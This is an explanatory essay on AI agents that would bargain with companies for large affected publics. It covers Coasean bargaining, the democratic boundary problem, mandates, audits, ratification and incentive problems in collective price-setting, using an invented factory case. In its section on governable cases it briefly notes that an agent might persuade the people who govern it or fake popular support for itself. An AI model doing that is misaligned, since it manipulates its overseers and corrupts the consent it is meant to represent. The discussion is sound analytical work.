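# AI agents that negotiate for affected publics, and how their mandates are approved, audited and reviewed

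## What does it mean for an AI agent to negotiate for an affected public?

An affected public is the people whose interests a project affects, whether or not they are organised or hold a legal claim. Residents downwind of a factory are one example. They are usually too many and too scattered to bargain with the company, so some writers propose that an AI agent do it for them. The agent is software, typically built on a large language model, that takes instructions, exchanges offers with the company or the company's own agent, and can accept or refuse terms. The proposal rests on a 1960 economic argument about bargaining over pollution. Much of its vocabulary comes from agency law, the rules that govern one person acting for another.

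### Bargaining with a polluter

A factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the damage his smoke does to the houses next door, so he produces more smoke than he would if he had to pay for that damage. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality. The standard remedies were to tax the smoke, make the owner liable for the damage, or keep factories out of residential districts. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that such remedies often give poor results. Protecting the neighbours also harms the factory, he argued, so the aim should be to avoid the greater harm.

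In his worked example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and increasing the herd from two steers to three destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher liable, he pays $3 in damages for the third steer. If it does not, the farmer will pay up to $3 to have the herd kept at two, and a rancher who keeps the third steer gives up that money. The third steer costs the rancher $3 under either rule, so the herd ends up the same size. The entitlement, which is the legal starting point of the bargain, determines who pays whom.

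*Solving the problem*, part of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, includes an exercise in which a noisy robot factory disturbs the sleep of nurses who live nearby. Cutting the factory's output from 120 to 80 would reduce its profit by $1,600 and would be worth $4,000 to the nurses. If the factory has the right to make noise, the nurses can pay it to cut output, and any payment between those two sums leaves both sides better off. Their bargaining power determines how they divide the $2,400 net gain. If the nurses have a right to undisturbed sleep, the factory has to pay them.

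All of this assumes that bargaining is free. Coase called that assumption very unrealistic and listed what a deal requires: finding the people to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. Economists call the costs of doing these things transaction costs. They may be small between two neighbours but high when smoke affects a whole town. Coase thought government regulation was particularly likely to improve matters when many people are involved. The textbook's second bargain, between fishermen and the banana growers who pollute their water, avoids the problem by assuming that each side finds a single body it trusts and that everyone abides by the result.

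Advocates of AI agents hope to make that assumption more realistic. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that economists have speculated about a "Coasean Singularity", in which agents cut transaction costs dramatically and people reach efficient agreements tailored to their own case. But lower transaction costs remove only some of the obstacles. CORE Econ also lists missing information, unenforceable contracts, and parties who lack the money to buy what they want. Its example is the chemical PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon in West Virginia from the early 1950s and which polluted local water. For many years only the company knew anything about the effects, and the law had established neither a right to use the chemical nor a right to water free of it. In 2017 DuPont settled more than 3,550 lawsuits for $671 million, denying wrongdoing. Easier negotiation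 would have done little for those residents in 1960, because they did not know they had anything to negotiate about.

Incentives can defeat a bargain too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate jobs, and considers giving every worker an AI agent to bargain on her behalf. In the model, this fails even when negotiation costs nothing. The externality is between firms, so a deal between one firm and its own workers can't correct it, and each firm still gains by automating no matter what the others do. A single factory and its neighbours are better placed because the party that causes the harm and the people who suffer it can both take part in the negotiation, though the problem could return if there were ten factories in the same valley.

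### Principals and mandates

A principal is the person or body that an agent acts for and takes instructions from. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, lists five duties that an agent owes its principal: loyalty, obedience to the authority actually granted, confidentiality, candour and diligence. The duties come from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a statement of American agency law.

The mandate is the record of that authority. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, defines a mandate by its goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. It also requires that the principal create the mandate through their own act of authorisation and be able to revoke it. This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, since the person who sets it gives it a task and can change that task at will. A negotiating agent needs a fuller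 record, which must state what the agent may seek, accept, disclose and refuse, for how long, and who authorised it.

Ferreira also distinguishes the principal from the owner, who keeps the system running and can shut it down. For example, a vendor may operate an agent that acts under a customer's mandate. Residents who relied on a commercial model would be in that customer's position. They could withdraw the mandate, but the power to shut down the system would remain with a company.

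A customer can give an agent the authorisation it needs by herself, but a public of ten thousand people who have never met needs a procedure for doing so. Each of them is a constituent, a person for whom the agent speaks, although no single constituent can instruct it. An affected public becomes a principal only when it has some means of giving instructions and withdrawing them, and much of the dispute about representative agents is about whether the available means are good enough.

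A party's reservation value, or limit, is the worst terms it would still accept. In the noisy robot factory example, the factory's limit is a payment of $1,600 and the nurses' limit is $4,000. Ratification is the later approval of an act or agreement that was not binding when made, as when union negotiators shake hands on a pay deal and the members then vote on it. The law sets conditions on when such approval counts.

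### Three roles that look alike

A personal agent serves one user. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial that the AI company Anthropic ran with real goods. In December 2025 its model Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded on a workplace messaging channel without asking anyone for approval, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel markets that randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned sellers $2.68 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. The people with the weaker model did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of both models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with fair in the middle. The size of the gap may differ elsewhere, because these were volunteers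 from one office trading things like ping-pong balls. Their failure to notice it is more worrying for a public, whose members would each hold a small share of one large deal and have no second deal to compare it with.

Personal agents can also negotiate with companies. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes agents that would negotiate licences with AI developers for individual artists and writers. Each creator licenses her own work and can set her own price, so nobody has to reconcile her wishes with other creators'.

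A mediator takes no side and helps people agree among themselves. The best-known AI example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. One language model drafts statements, another predicts how strongly participants would endorse them, and the system revises the drafts based on opinions and critiques. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI statements. It also cites Volpe's (2025) objection that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas did not argue that deliberation should aim at consensus. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform that combines mediation with personal agents that deliberate on behalf of their users.

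A representative agent speaks for many people at once against an opposing party. It needs some of a mediator's skills because the people it represents disagree with each other, but it must also take their side, which a mediator must not do. A mediator between a town and a factory succeeds when everyone signs, even on terms close to the least the town could bear, while the town's representative may have done its job when it walks away. Loyalty also works differently than it does for a personal agent, whose single user can say whether it served her. If the parent of an asthmatic child wants cleaner air and the tenant next door wants the money, no agent can be loyal to both without a rule for settling the matter between them.

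### The factory and the 10,000 residents

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents naming a joint price for a factory's extra pollution. The invented case here adapts that passage. A factory wants to raise its emissions, but the law forbids the increase unless the 10,000 people living nearby agree, so any payment goes from the factory to them. A representative agent negotiates for the residents and a corporate agent for the factory. The residents' mandate reads as follows.

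| The factory's offer | What the representative agent does |
|---|---|
| $6 million or more | May accept without asking |
| At least $4 million but less than $6 million | Must ask before accepting |
| Less than $4 million | Must refuse |
| Any sum, if the night-time emissions cap is part of the trade | Must refuse |

The reservation value is $4 million, and the ask-first band runs from there to $6 million. Shared equally, $4 million is $400 a resident and $6 million is $600, but the mandate does not require equal shares, which is a gap in it. The night-time cap is separate from the price scale. The residents do not know the most the factory would pay. If that amount is below $4 million, the right result is no deal.

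The pattern of two thresholds with a band between them comes from Liu's benchmark, which tests agents on disputes over things like refunds and medical bills. Each agent in the benchmark has a single simulated principal who replies immediately and by fixed rules. Residents cannot reply like that. If an offer of $5 million arrived on a Friday and expired on Monday, the agent would have to seek an answer before then from 10,000 people, or from somebody entitled to answer for them.

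A large group also has more trouble keeping its limit secret. When an agent in Liu's benchmark discloses its limit, the scripted counterparty offers exactly that amount and does not move again, as a rational opponent would. One person can share her limit with only her agent, but if 10,000 people, some of whom may work at the factory, have debated and approved a limit, the other side will probably learn it before the talks begin. The limit could be hidden from the residents too, but then it is unclear in what sense they approved it.

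### From the public to the review

No complete deployment of such a system is known. The process has six stages, and the evidence comes from experiments on individual stages. Several of these experiments used simulated parties, or volunteers with little at stake. Good results at one stage do not show that the stages would work together.

The process starts with identifying the affected public. A circle on a map, a model of where the smoke drifts and a register of property owners would produce different lists of residents. Tenants, or children at a school near the site, might appear on one list but not another. This leaves open who belongs to the public and who gets to decide.

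Some residents would take $100 for the extra smoke and others would refuse any sum. Whoever forms the mandate then has to decide how to turn their statements into a single limit of $4 million, and justify applying the night-time cap to a resident who would rather sell it.

The representative agent negotiates with a corporate agent that may run on a stronger model and will try to learn the representative's limit. Does the representative keep to its mandate under that pressure, and does it get more than the bare minimum?

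An audit trail records every stage as it happens, from constituents' statements through the mandate and negotiation to the outcome. Ferreira points out that a principal sees only traces of an agent's workings, which can differ from its actual state. An outsider should be able to tell from the trail whether the agent asked before it accepted $5 million, and whether the people it asked had the right to answer.

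Residents can approve the mandate before talks open, or approve an offer during the talks when the agent can't accept it without asking them. If the agent signed without asking, or if nobody had properly authorised it, residents can only give approval by ratifying the deal afterwards. This leaves open who can approve on everyone's behalf and whether silence counts as approval.

Retrospective review comes last, perhaps years later. A reviewer examines whether the residents validly approved the mandate and whether the agent followed it, with power to confirm, change or revoke. Suppose the reviewer finds that the survey behind the $4 million figure left out every tenant. By then the factory has built its new plant and the other residents have spent the money, so the reviewer has to work out what can still be undone and who would pay for it.

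## Who belongs to the affected public?

In the factory case, the law requires the agreement of the people living nearby, but someone has to decide who counts as nearby. Suppose the town votes on this, and people in the next valley want to take part because they say the smoke reaches them too. A second vote could decide whether to admit them, but the same dispute would arise over who votes in that one. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, quotes Frederick Whelan's 1983 conclusion that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about boundaries, because a group has to exist before it can vote on anything.

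Arrhenius replies that no one has to settle membership by a vote. In his view, given a theory of which effects count, we can use evidence to find out whom a decision affects. Similarly, he points out that utilitarians want to maximise well-being but don't use that principle to define well-being.

Arrhenius's reply ends the regress in principle, but in the factory case somebody still has to choose the theory and commission the smoke model. That person could add or remove a whole street by changing an assumption about the wind. Arrhenius also expects reasonable people to disagree about which effects count.

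### Affected or subjected

Under the all-affected principle, a person should have a say in a decision if it affects her interests. The philosopher Robert Goodin defended a broad version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He restated it in *Democratically Binding* (2011) as including everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect.

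The word "possible" avoids a circularity that another theorist, David Miller, has described. If a council is choosing between two sites for a dump and only one would harm a village, nobody can tell whether the decision harms the village until the council has made it. Goodin's version includes the village from the start. But it also includes nearly everyone else, so it doesn't help in drawing up a list for one factory. Goodin accepts that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything.

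Extra voters can do harm when members are paid. Goodin thinks they do none, because people with nothing at stake will vote at random, but someone who lives 200 miles away and receives an equal share of $4 million has a financial reason to vote for the smoke. Adding people like her also reduces everyone else's share, from $400 each with 10,000 names on the roll to $200 each with 20,000.

Arrhenius's narrower version suits the factory better. A person has a stake if some of the possible outcomes would be better for her than others. One site would harm the village and the other would not, so the village has a stake whichever site the council picks. Arrhenius would also scale people's influence to the probability that they have something at stake, so most people would have little or no influence over most decisions. For the factory, this means comparing people's lives with and without the extra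 smoke.

People can have a stake in a decision without being entitled to vote on it. Robert Nozick objected to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it by describing a woman who receives four marriage proposals. Her choice matters greatly to all four men, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Arrhenius answers that people can have different kinds and degrees of influence. In this case, the woman has a veto, and the suitors may try to influence her with flowers and poems.

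Under the rival all-subjected principle, only the people whom a decision legally binds have a claim to take part in it. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, counts Vuko Andrić and Ludvig Beckman among its defenders. Andrić bases his argument on the conceptual link between democracy and self-government.

Critics doubt that this principle includes as few people as it seems to. On Arrhenius's reading, South African law already binds a Swede at home, because she would be liable to prosecution if she went to South Africa and broke it. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that states also claim the right to punish foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism abroad. Beckman has suggested counting only people who have legal duties and are also subject to the institutions that enforce them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and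 Arrhenius (2024) still find serious difficulties in the best version of the principle, and suggest treating legal subjection as one way of being affected.

A narrower definition that counts only people bound by a decision leaves out someone who coughs because of the factory's smoke, since the smoke harms her without binding her to anything. The definition does include the people who give up their power to block the extra emissions, because the agreement binds them. But the law already determines who has that power, so applying the definition to the factory only reproduces the list that needed checking.

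### Who has a stake in the factory

Residents downwind qualify under both principles, since they breathe the smoke and the agreement ends their right to refuse it. Commuters who work near the plant breathe the same air all day but have no such right, so only the all-affected principle includes them. Stockholm had a similar dispute over its local referendum on congestion charges, because only city residents could vote and many argued that suburban commuters should have had a vote too.

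People who would get jobs at the larger plant also belong to the affected public, because a gain is a stake just as a loss is. They may want the deal on almost any terms, and if enough of them were on the roll, their votes would lower the $4 million limit. The corporate agent is also already pressing for the expansion they want. One option is to give them a right to be heard but no vote on the limit, though a worker who lives beside the factory fence should still have the same vote as her neighbours.

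Goodin would rely on guardians to represent children, and he mentions proposals to give parents extra votes to cast on their children's behalf. He warns that a guardian must be willing to act on the child's interests when they differ from her own. A cash payment would make this very hard, since a parent can spend the money this year while the child may live with damaged lungs for decades.

Goodin thinks guardians work badly for people several generations away, and would protect them through public duties that a commissioner for the future might enforce. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we cannot affect people that distant, so excluding them does not breach the all-affected principle. Most future residents near the factory are much closer in time, such as a family that moves into the street in three years. A roll drawn up today cannot include them, but an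 agreement with an expiry date would let them take part in the next one.

Consumers are the hardest group to classify. Suppose the extra output saves a million of them $1 each. With one vote per person, they would outnumber the residents by a hundred to one. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects them compared with others. If the smoke costs each resident $400, the residents would have a combined weight of 4 million against the consumers' 1 million. But someone would have to measure those losses, and anyone who understood the weighting would have a reason to exaggerate their own. It is simpler to leave consumers off the roll. Their potential gain is already partly reflected in the sales that pay for the company's offer.

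### Drawing up the roll

The easiest method is to enrol everyone who lives within a set area. Goodin treats residence as a proxy that once worked well, because people who live close together tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply and on more subjects, which gives them a reason to make decisions together. It works less well for pollution that crosses borders. All of Copenhagen was within 40 kilometres of Barsebäck, a nuclear plant on the Swedish coast, but Arrhenius notes that the Danes had hardly any democratic influence over where Sweden put it. A residence roll also misses commuters and people with no settled address. Once people heard about a payment, some would give false addresses, and the company could move employees into the area before the cut-off date.

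Requiring proof of exposure follows the all-affected principle more closely. The proof could come from a smoke model, air monitors or medical tests. But this method misses people who can't get a test, and everyone if the harm is still unknown, as it was to DuPont's neighbours in West Virginia in 1960. A company can also run its plant more cleanly on test days, and residents can invent symptoms.

Voluntary registration lets commuters and other overlooked people add themselves to the affected public, but few may do so. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2% of those eligible opted in. At that rate, 200 people would register in the factory case. Residents with several hundred dollars at stake would probably register at a higher rate, but people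 who cannot read the notice would still be left out. A roll with open registration is also the easiest kind to fill with invented names, and either side could organise its supporters to register.

Automatic inclusion with a right to leave, which many class-action settlements use, solves the problem of low turnout by counting people who don't respond as members. It leaves out anyone missing from the original list, such as a subtenant. If the list is out of date, someone could vote in the name of a neighbour who has died or moved away. If the company sent the notices, it could make them easy to ignore. The right to leave also has limited value, because a resident who leaves the roll is still exposed to the smoke.

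For the factory, the least bad option is probably for an independent body to automatically enrol everyone living where the model predicts extra smoke, and to let commuters and others apply with evidence. The body would also have to check that each name belongs to one living person, without shutting out people who lack identity papers.

### The shareholder comparison

Investment funds avoid most of these difficulties because they know who their investors are and how much each has invested. Fund managers usually vote a fund's shares, often with little idea of what the investors want. Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative based on her answers to multiple-choice and open-ended questions. When a company puts a proposal to its shareholders, the representative would estimate how likely she would be to support it.

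The fund would multiply each investor's probability of supporting a proposal by that investor's share of the money and add up the results. If one investor holds 90% of the money and is 40% likely to support a proposal, and another holds 10% and is 80% likely, the estimated support is 44%. The fund could split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. Investors would receive an explanation of each vote and could correct their representatives. Fulay and colleagues also hope that models will one day predict how an investor would vote if she had more time and knowledge.

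They have not tried this on real shareholders, and suggest checking the predictions against investors' actual votes. They also cite evidence that language models predict the views of majority groups better than those of minorities, though detailed personal information seems to reduce the gap. The representatives would vote on fixed proposals, so would not have to bargain over terms.

The register determines who is a member and how much each vote counts, but neither rule works in the factory case. If votes were weighted by money, a landlord with forty flats would outvote all his tenants, although they are the ones breathing the smoke. The factory's shareholders could also approve the expansion using an accurate register that included nobody living downwind.

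### Conditions for a governable case

*Resourced Authority*, a preprint by Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), presents a mathematical model of a community that decides whether an AI agent may keep running. It reports no trial. In each round, people pledge a special currency either to authorise the agent or to halt it. If net support is high enough, the agent gets a licence for a limited amount of computing power, under a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise.

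The model measures each side's support by adding the square roots of the pledges and squaring the total, so many small pledges count for more than one large one. Five supporters who pledge 4 each produce a score of 100. A single objector who pledges 36 scores 36 and loses, although she pledged more than the five supporters combined. If she could pose as nine people pledging 4 each, her score would be 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that every participant is a verified, distinct human and leave the verification to other systems. They also take the community's membership as given.

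They list seven conditions that make an agent suitable for this kind of governance. The factory would meet some of them:

| Condition | Does the factory meet it? |
|---|---|
| A bounded, identifiable community | Partly. The law names the people nearby, but its outer edge is open to dispute. |
| Consequential but reversible effects | Partly. The factory can cut its emissions again, but lung damage may last. |
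| Genuine disagreement | Yes. Some people want the money or the jobs, and others want the cleaner air. |
| Outcomes that someone can attest | Partly. Instruments can measure emissions, but tracing one person's illness to them is much harder. |
| Repeated operation | Only if the agreement expires and needs renewal. |
| Standing to authorise | Yes, because the law in the invented case requires the residents' consent. |
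| Operation that scales with computing power | No. A factory does not run on a computing budget. |

Attestation is the most serious weakness. In the model, the company that runs the agent posts a bond, which goes to the people harmed if a trusted verifier finds harm. Chandra and colleagues consider the mechanism unsuitable where harm is diffuse, delayed or contested, and harm from smoke is often all three. Residents could still vote on whether to allow the emissions, but they could not count on getting the credible finding of harm needed for compensation.

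The analogy does not extend to what the community controls. In the preprint, the agent causes the harm, so cutting off its computing power stops the harm. In the invented case, the factory causes the harm, and the agent represents the people who suffer it. If the residents shut their agent down before it signed anything, the factory would still need their consent. Shutting it down after it had signed would not stop the smoke.

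Chandra and colleagues leave open a problem that also applies to the factory. An agent can persuade the people who govern it, or fake popular support for itself. A representative agent would talk to thousands of residents. Somebody else should keep the roll, because the agent could otherwise favour applicants likely to approve its deal.

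## How could thousands of people bargain with a company through agents?

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, the source of the factory example, gives a detailed answer. Krier leads the Frontier Policy Development team at the AI company Google DeepMind, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks governments rely on blunt bans largely because transaction costs have always been too high for thousands of people to strike a deal. If AI agents cut those costs to pennies, people could settle many of these conflicts themselves. He has in mind artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work. He reports no trial.

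### Clubs, prices and votes

Each person would have an agent that learns her preferences and advocates for her. In one of Krier's examples, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery company's agent then works out whether it is cheaper to pay the fee or take another route. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price for her.

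The agents form a coalition when a project affects a whole neighbourhood. For example, when a developer wants to put up an ugly building, the homeowners join what Krier calls a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and the software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The software is then a representative agent, because it negotiates with the developer on behalf of all the homeowners. If the developer accepts, every member is paid the same price. Nothing gets built if the site is worth less to the developer than the club's asking price.

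A homeowner could still name an absurd sum, so Krier proposes that people who keep making extreme demands lose voting weight or pay a regular charge, set as a percentage of the price they claim. He models the charge on the Harberger tax, under which owners state the value of their own property and pay tax on that figure. Someone who valued her house at $10 million to block a development would pay tax on that amount. Krier also proposes that a coalition that blocks a project compensate everyone who loses by its refusal, such as people elsewhere who would have paid lower rents.

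So that money does not decide everything, Krier would have agents switch between a market mode, in which willingness to pay determines the outcome, and a democratic mode, in which each person has one vote. He assigns delivery routes to the market and "neighborhood character" to the vote. But he settles the dispute over the ugly building by price, even though it concerns the character of a neighbourhood. A rich homeowner can outbid ten neighbours but cannot outvote them, so whoever chooses the mode strongly influences the result.

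The state would define property rights, run the courts and forbid some things, such as making a deadly pathogen, no matter how much anyone offered to pay. If a delivery company agreed to pay a clean-air fee and then refused, a court would make it pay.

### Three households and a developer

Krier claims that members of the club do best by reporting their minimums honestly. A member who overstates their minimum might lose the deal and, because everyone receives the common price, "padding your number doesn't boost your check". His claim depends on how the software gets from the private figures to the common price, which he does not explain.

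Suppose the club has three households, whose true minimums are $2,000, $5,000 and $20,000. The developer will pay up to $45,000 in total. The minimums add up to $27,000, so the project would create an $18,000 gain for the four parties to share. Three simple payment rules give very different results.

| What each household receives | Cost to the developer if everyone is honest | Result |
|---|---|---|
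| The minimum it stated | $27,000 | The project goes ahead, but padding pays |
| A common price that all three accept ($20,000) | $60,000 | No deal |
| A common price that two of the three accept ($5,000) | $15,000 | The project goes ahead, and the third household is $15,000 short |

Under the first rule, the $2,000 household could claim $10,000. The total would rise to $35,000, which the developer would still pay, and the household would be $8,000 better off for lying. But if each of the three households added $7,000 to its true figure, the total would be $48,000 and they would all lose the deal.

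A common price removes much of this temptation. The first household receives the same payment whether it enters $2,000 or $4,000. But the household that sets the price can still gain by overstating its figure. Under the majority rule, that is the second household. If it enters $14,000 instead of $5,000, the developer pays each household $14,000, or $42,000 in total, and the second household gains $9,000 by lying. Under the unanimous rule, the third household sets the price, and it could push the price above $20,000 if the developer were richer.

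Krier's claim would hold if the developer needed only two of the three plots. It could buy from the two cheapest sellers and pay each $20,000, the lowest price the third household would accept. Neither seller could raise that price, because the third household's minimum sets it. But the developer cannot put up an ugly building that affects only two of the households. *Mechanism Design for the Environment* makes the same point about air or sea pollution, where a polluter usually cannot choose which group to pollute.

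In 1973, the economist Theodore Groves described schemes that reward honesty even when a project affects everyone. Here, each household would receive what remains of the developer's $45,000 after subtracting the other two households' stated minimums. Its own stated minimum could determine whether the deal happens, but not how much it receives, so it would have no reason to lie. The payments would be $20,000, $23,000 and $38,000, or $81,000 in all, and someone would have to provide the $36,000 that the developer won't pay. The shortfall grows with the group because every household receives its own minimum plus the project's entire gain, so with 10,000 households the scheme would pay out that gain 10,000 times.

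The majority price is the cheapest of these rules and the most likely to produce a deal. It leaves the developer $30,000 ahead and the first household $3,000 ahead, while the second household breaks even and the third loses $15,000. The total gain is $18,000, so an economist could call the result efficient, but the three households together are $12,000 worse off than if the developer had never come.

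### Why free messages do not reveal true minimums

Even if the three households' agents could exchange a million messages for free, none of these results would change, because the developer and the club would still have no reason to believe the figures they receive.

The Coase theorem is the idea in economics that free bargaining leads to an efficient result. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, ranks it among the most influential and controversial ideas in economics since the Second World War. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, argues that the theorem matters only if efficient negotiation is likely, because otherwise it amounts to the claim that people who negotiate efficiently will get efficient results.

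Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, explains how private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides, using a beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's apple trees. Suppose some extra bees would be worth $10 to the apple-grower and would cost the beekeeper $8. The grower does not know her cost, and paying the full $10 would leave him no profit, so he offers $7. She refuses, and they miss a deal that would have left them $2 better off in total. If she named the fee instead, she might ask for $12 because she does not know what the bees are worth to him, and the deal would still fail.

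Maskin blames this on monopoly power rather than on externalities. With many beekeepers and many growers, none large enough to influence the price, private agreements could come close to an efficient result. That argument doesn't apply to the factory, which is the only buyer of the residents' consent. A coalition, which Krier calls a "digital union", turns the 10,000 residents into a single seller. Like any union, it gets its power from being the only party on its side, so the residents and the factory end up in the same position as the beekeeper and the apple-grower.

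The residents also have to agree among themselves. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person alone knows what a yes is worth to them. They proved that if these values are independent, the probability of an efficient yes falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the efficient answer.

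Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain why bargaining gets harder as the group grows. People have a reason to exaggerate their losses from a change or understate their gains. Only the fear of spoiling a deal they would profit from keeps them honest. That fear is weaker in a large group because one person's reported figure has almost no effect on the decision.

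Krier's warning that overstating might lose the deal has some force among three households but hardly any in a town. Suppose the lowest payments that the 10,000 residents would truly accept from the factory add up to $4 million. A resident who adds $1,000 to her own figure raises the asking price by 0.025%, which is very unlikely to change the factory's answer. If all the residents reason the same way and add $1,000, the asking price rises to $14 million.

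Lehrer and Neeman conclude that voluntary bargaining fails in large groups. Either almost nothing changes, or the group forces the change on some of its members. Their most striking real case is American oil. Owners of wells on the same field were businesses bargaining over money, with no one's health at stake, and they generally agreed that running the field as a single operation was more efficient. But they also had to agree on how to share the proceeds. As late as 1975, more than a century after oil was first discovered in the United States, up to 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully run as single operations.

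The proofs have limits. A company would not need to know who was exaggerating if it could afford to pay every resident the highest minimum that any of them might accept. If that minimum were $20,000, paying 10,000 people would cost $200 million, so this works only for projects worth far more than the harm they do. Lehrer and Neeman also show that their result fails if people's values all move together, so that the project is good for everyone or bad for everyone. They consider this less realistic than a group in which neighbours' views are related but one person's opinion is weak evidence of the whole town's.

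Krier expects an agent to build a detailed model of its user over many conversations, and such an agent might work out, without asking, the lowest payment she would accept. But he also wants the agent to be her loyal advocate, and a loyal advocate would overstate that figure whenever doing so benefited her. A rule that every agent must report honestly would require it to act against its own user, and residents who knew about the rule could complain about smoke for months beforehand to influence the estimate. Krier mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. These could keep a resident's figure secret, but they could not prove that she would refuse a dollar less.

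### What the ways around a veto give up

The most familiar solution is majority rule. If the developer names a price and the households vote on it, each household does best by voting honestly, because the price does not depend on anyone's stated minimum. This works just as well with 10,000 people as with three. However, the developer has every reason to offer the smallest sum that will win the vote, and any household that is outvoted loses its right to refuse. A higher threshold would protect more people, but it would also let each remaining objector demand more. Even if a deal needed 90% support, it could still leave 1,000 people worse off in a town of 10,000.

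Maskin's own solution also gives up voluntary agreement. When nobody can be excluded from the benefits of a deal, each person gains by refusing to sign and enjoying the benefits for free. He would have the government charge people who don't sign the same fee the contract sets for those who do. He argues that the same reasoning applies to harms like smoke.

A second solution is for an independent body to estimate what the smoke costs residents and have the company pay that amount. Residents could not raise their payments by exaggerating the harm, because the payments would not depend on what they said. Lehrer and Neeman accept that surveys can show how preferences are spread across a population, so the body might know fairly well whether a project was worthwhile overall. It would know much less about which people to compensate. If it correctly estimated that the three households' minimums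 averaged $9,000 and paid each of them that sum, the first would receive $7,000 more than its minimum and the third $11,000 less.

Medical records and air monitors could make the estimates more accurate, but they wouldn't show how much someone minds losing the use of her garden. Krier says planners lack this kind of knowledge and agents could supply it, so estimating harms gives up much of what made his proposal attractive. Residents would also lose the right to say no, since they would receive compensation whether or not they agreed to the project.

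Taxing stated prices keeps the decision with the residents, but the right rate is hard to set. Suppose a household would receive the price it names and thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer will pay it. Adding $100 to an honest price would then gain the household about $30 on average. A one-off charge of 30% of the stated price would cancel that gain. At 10%, the household would still gain by overstating its price. At 50%, it would do better to understate its price and risk having to accept a bad deal. The right rate depends on the chance of a sale, which differs between projects and which the tax authority doesn't know.

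The tax also falls on honest people. At a rate of 10%, the third household would pay $2,000 for truthfully stating its minimum, while the first would pay $200. The family that the project would hurt most would pay the most to keep a right it already had. If the tax were charged every year, a family short of cash might lower its price to reduce the bill, and the developer could then buy its consent for less than the harm the project would cause it.

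Krier's other deterrent goes further by making people who refuse a project compensate those who would have benefited. If the building would have saved tenants elsewhere $50,000 in rent, the three households would owe them that amount for refusing it. This makes the right to refuse much weaker than an ordinary veto, and in practice transfers part of the entitlement to the people who want the project. The tenants' agents would also have a reason to exaggerate the rent savings.

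Another possibility is to check neighbours' reports against each other. Lehrer and Neeman discuss earlier work showing that even a slight correlation between people's private information can be enough to make them report it honestly. The organiser offers each person a set of bets on what the others will report, designed so that lying loses money. They doubt that this would work in a large group, partly because they expected it to be too expensive to track everyone's position relative to everyone else. Agents that could do this cheaply weaken that objection. But the organiser would still need to know what residents believe about particular neighbours, and a household with a rare illness might lose its bets because nobody else on the street reported anything similar.

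For a project as large as the factory, the most workable approach is probably to combine estimates of harm with a vote. People who can show unusual harm would need extra payments, and the deal would still bind some residents who had voted against it. Anyone who calls the result a voluntary bargain should have to say who voted no and what they received.

### What cheaper bargaining does change

Agents could greatly reduce the obstacles to bargaining other than private information. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that agents could do the tasks behind transaction costs very cheaply. Their paper is about markets and relies mainly on economic theory and existing studies. Residents' agents could find out what other towns had received for similar emissions. After the deal, they could also read the air monitors every hour, which a volunteer committee would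 be unlikely to keep doing for long.

Agents could also be more patient than people. Standard models of bargaining assume that people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce. Shahidi and colleagues write that an agent's scarce resource is computing power, so it can start negotiating earlier, hold many negotiations at once and keep going for longer. This could make holdouts worse. A homeowner who once would have settled out of exhaustion could leave her agent to repeat the same demand for a year, while the developer paid interest on an empty site. The developer could also use agents against the residents, by opening 10,000 separate conversations and offering private deals before they had formed a coalition.

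When something takes almost no effort, people do much more of it. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, where if AI makes tailored cover letters easy to write, employers receive a flood of them and find it harder to pick the right person. Claims against a factory could multiply in the same way, with thousands of agents objecting to every change in its operating hours, some of them on behalf of people who do not exist.

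A reader who commented on the essay on the Cosmos Institute's website raised a related objection, that some transaction costs are useful because the effort of overcoming them shows what people really want. A resident who spends an evening at a planning meeting shows that she cares about the outcome, whereas an objection filed automatically by her agent shows very little. But an evening meeting also excludes residents who work nights.

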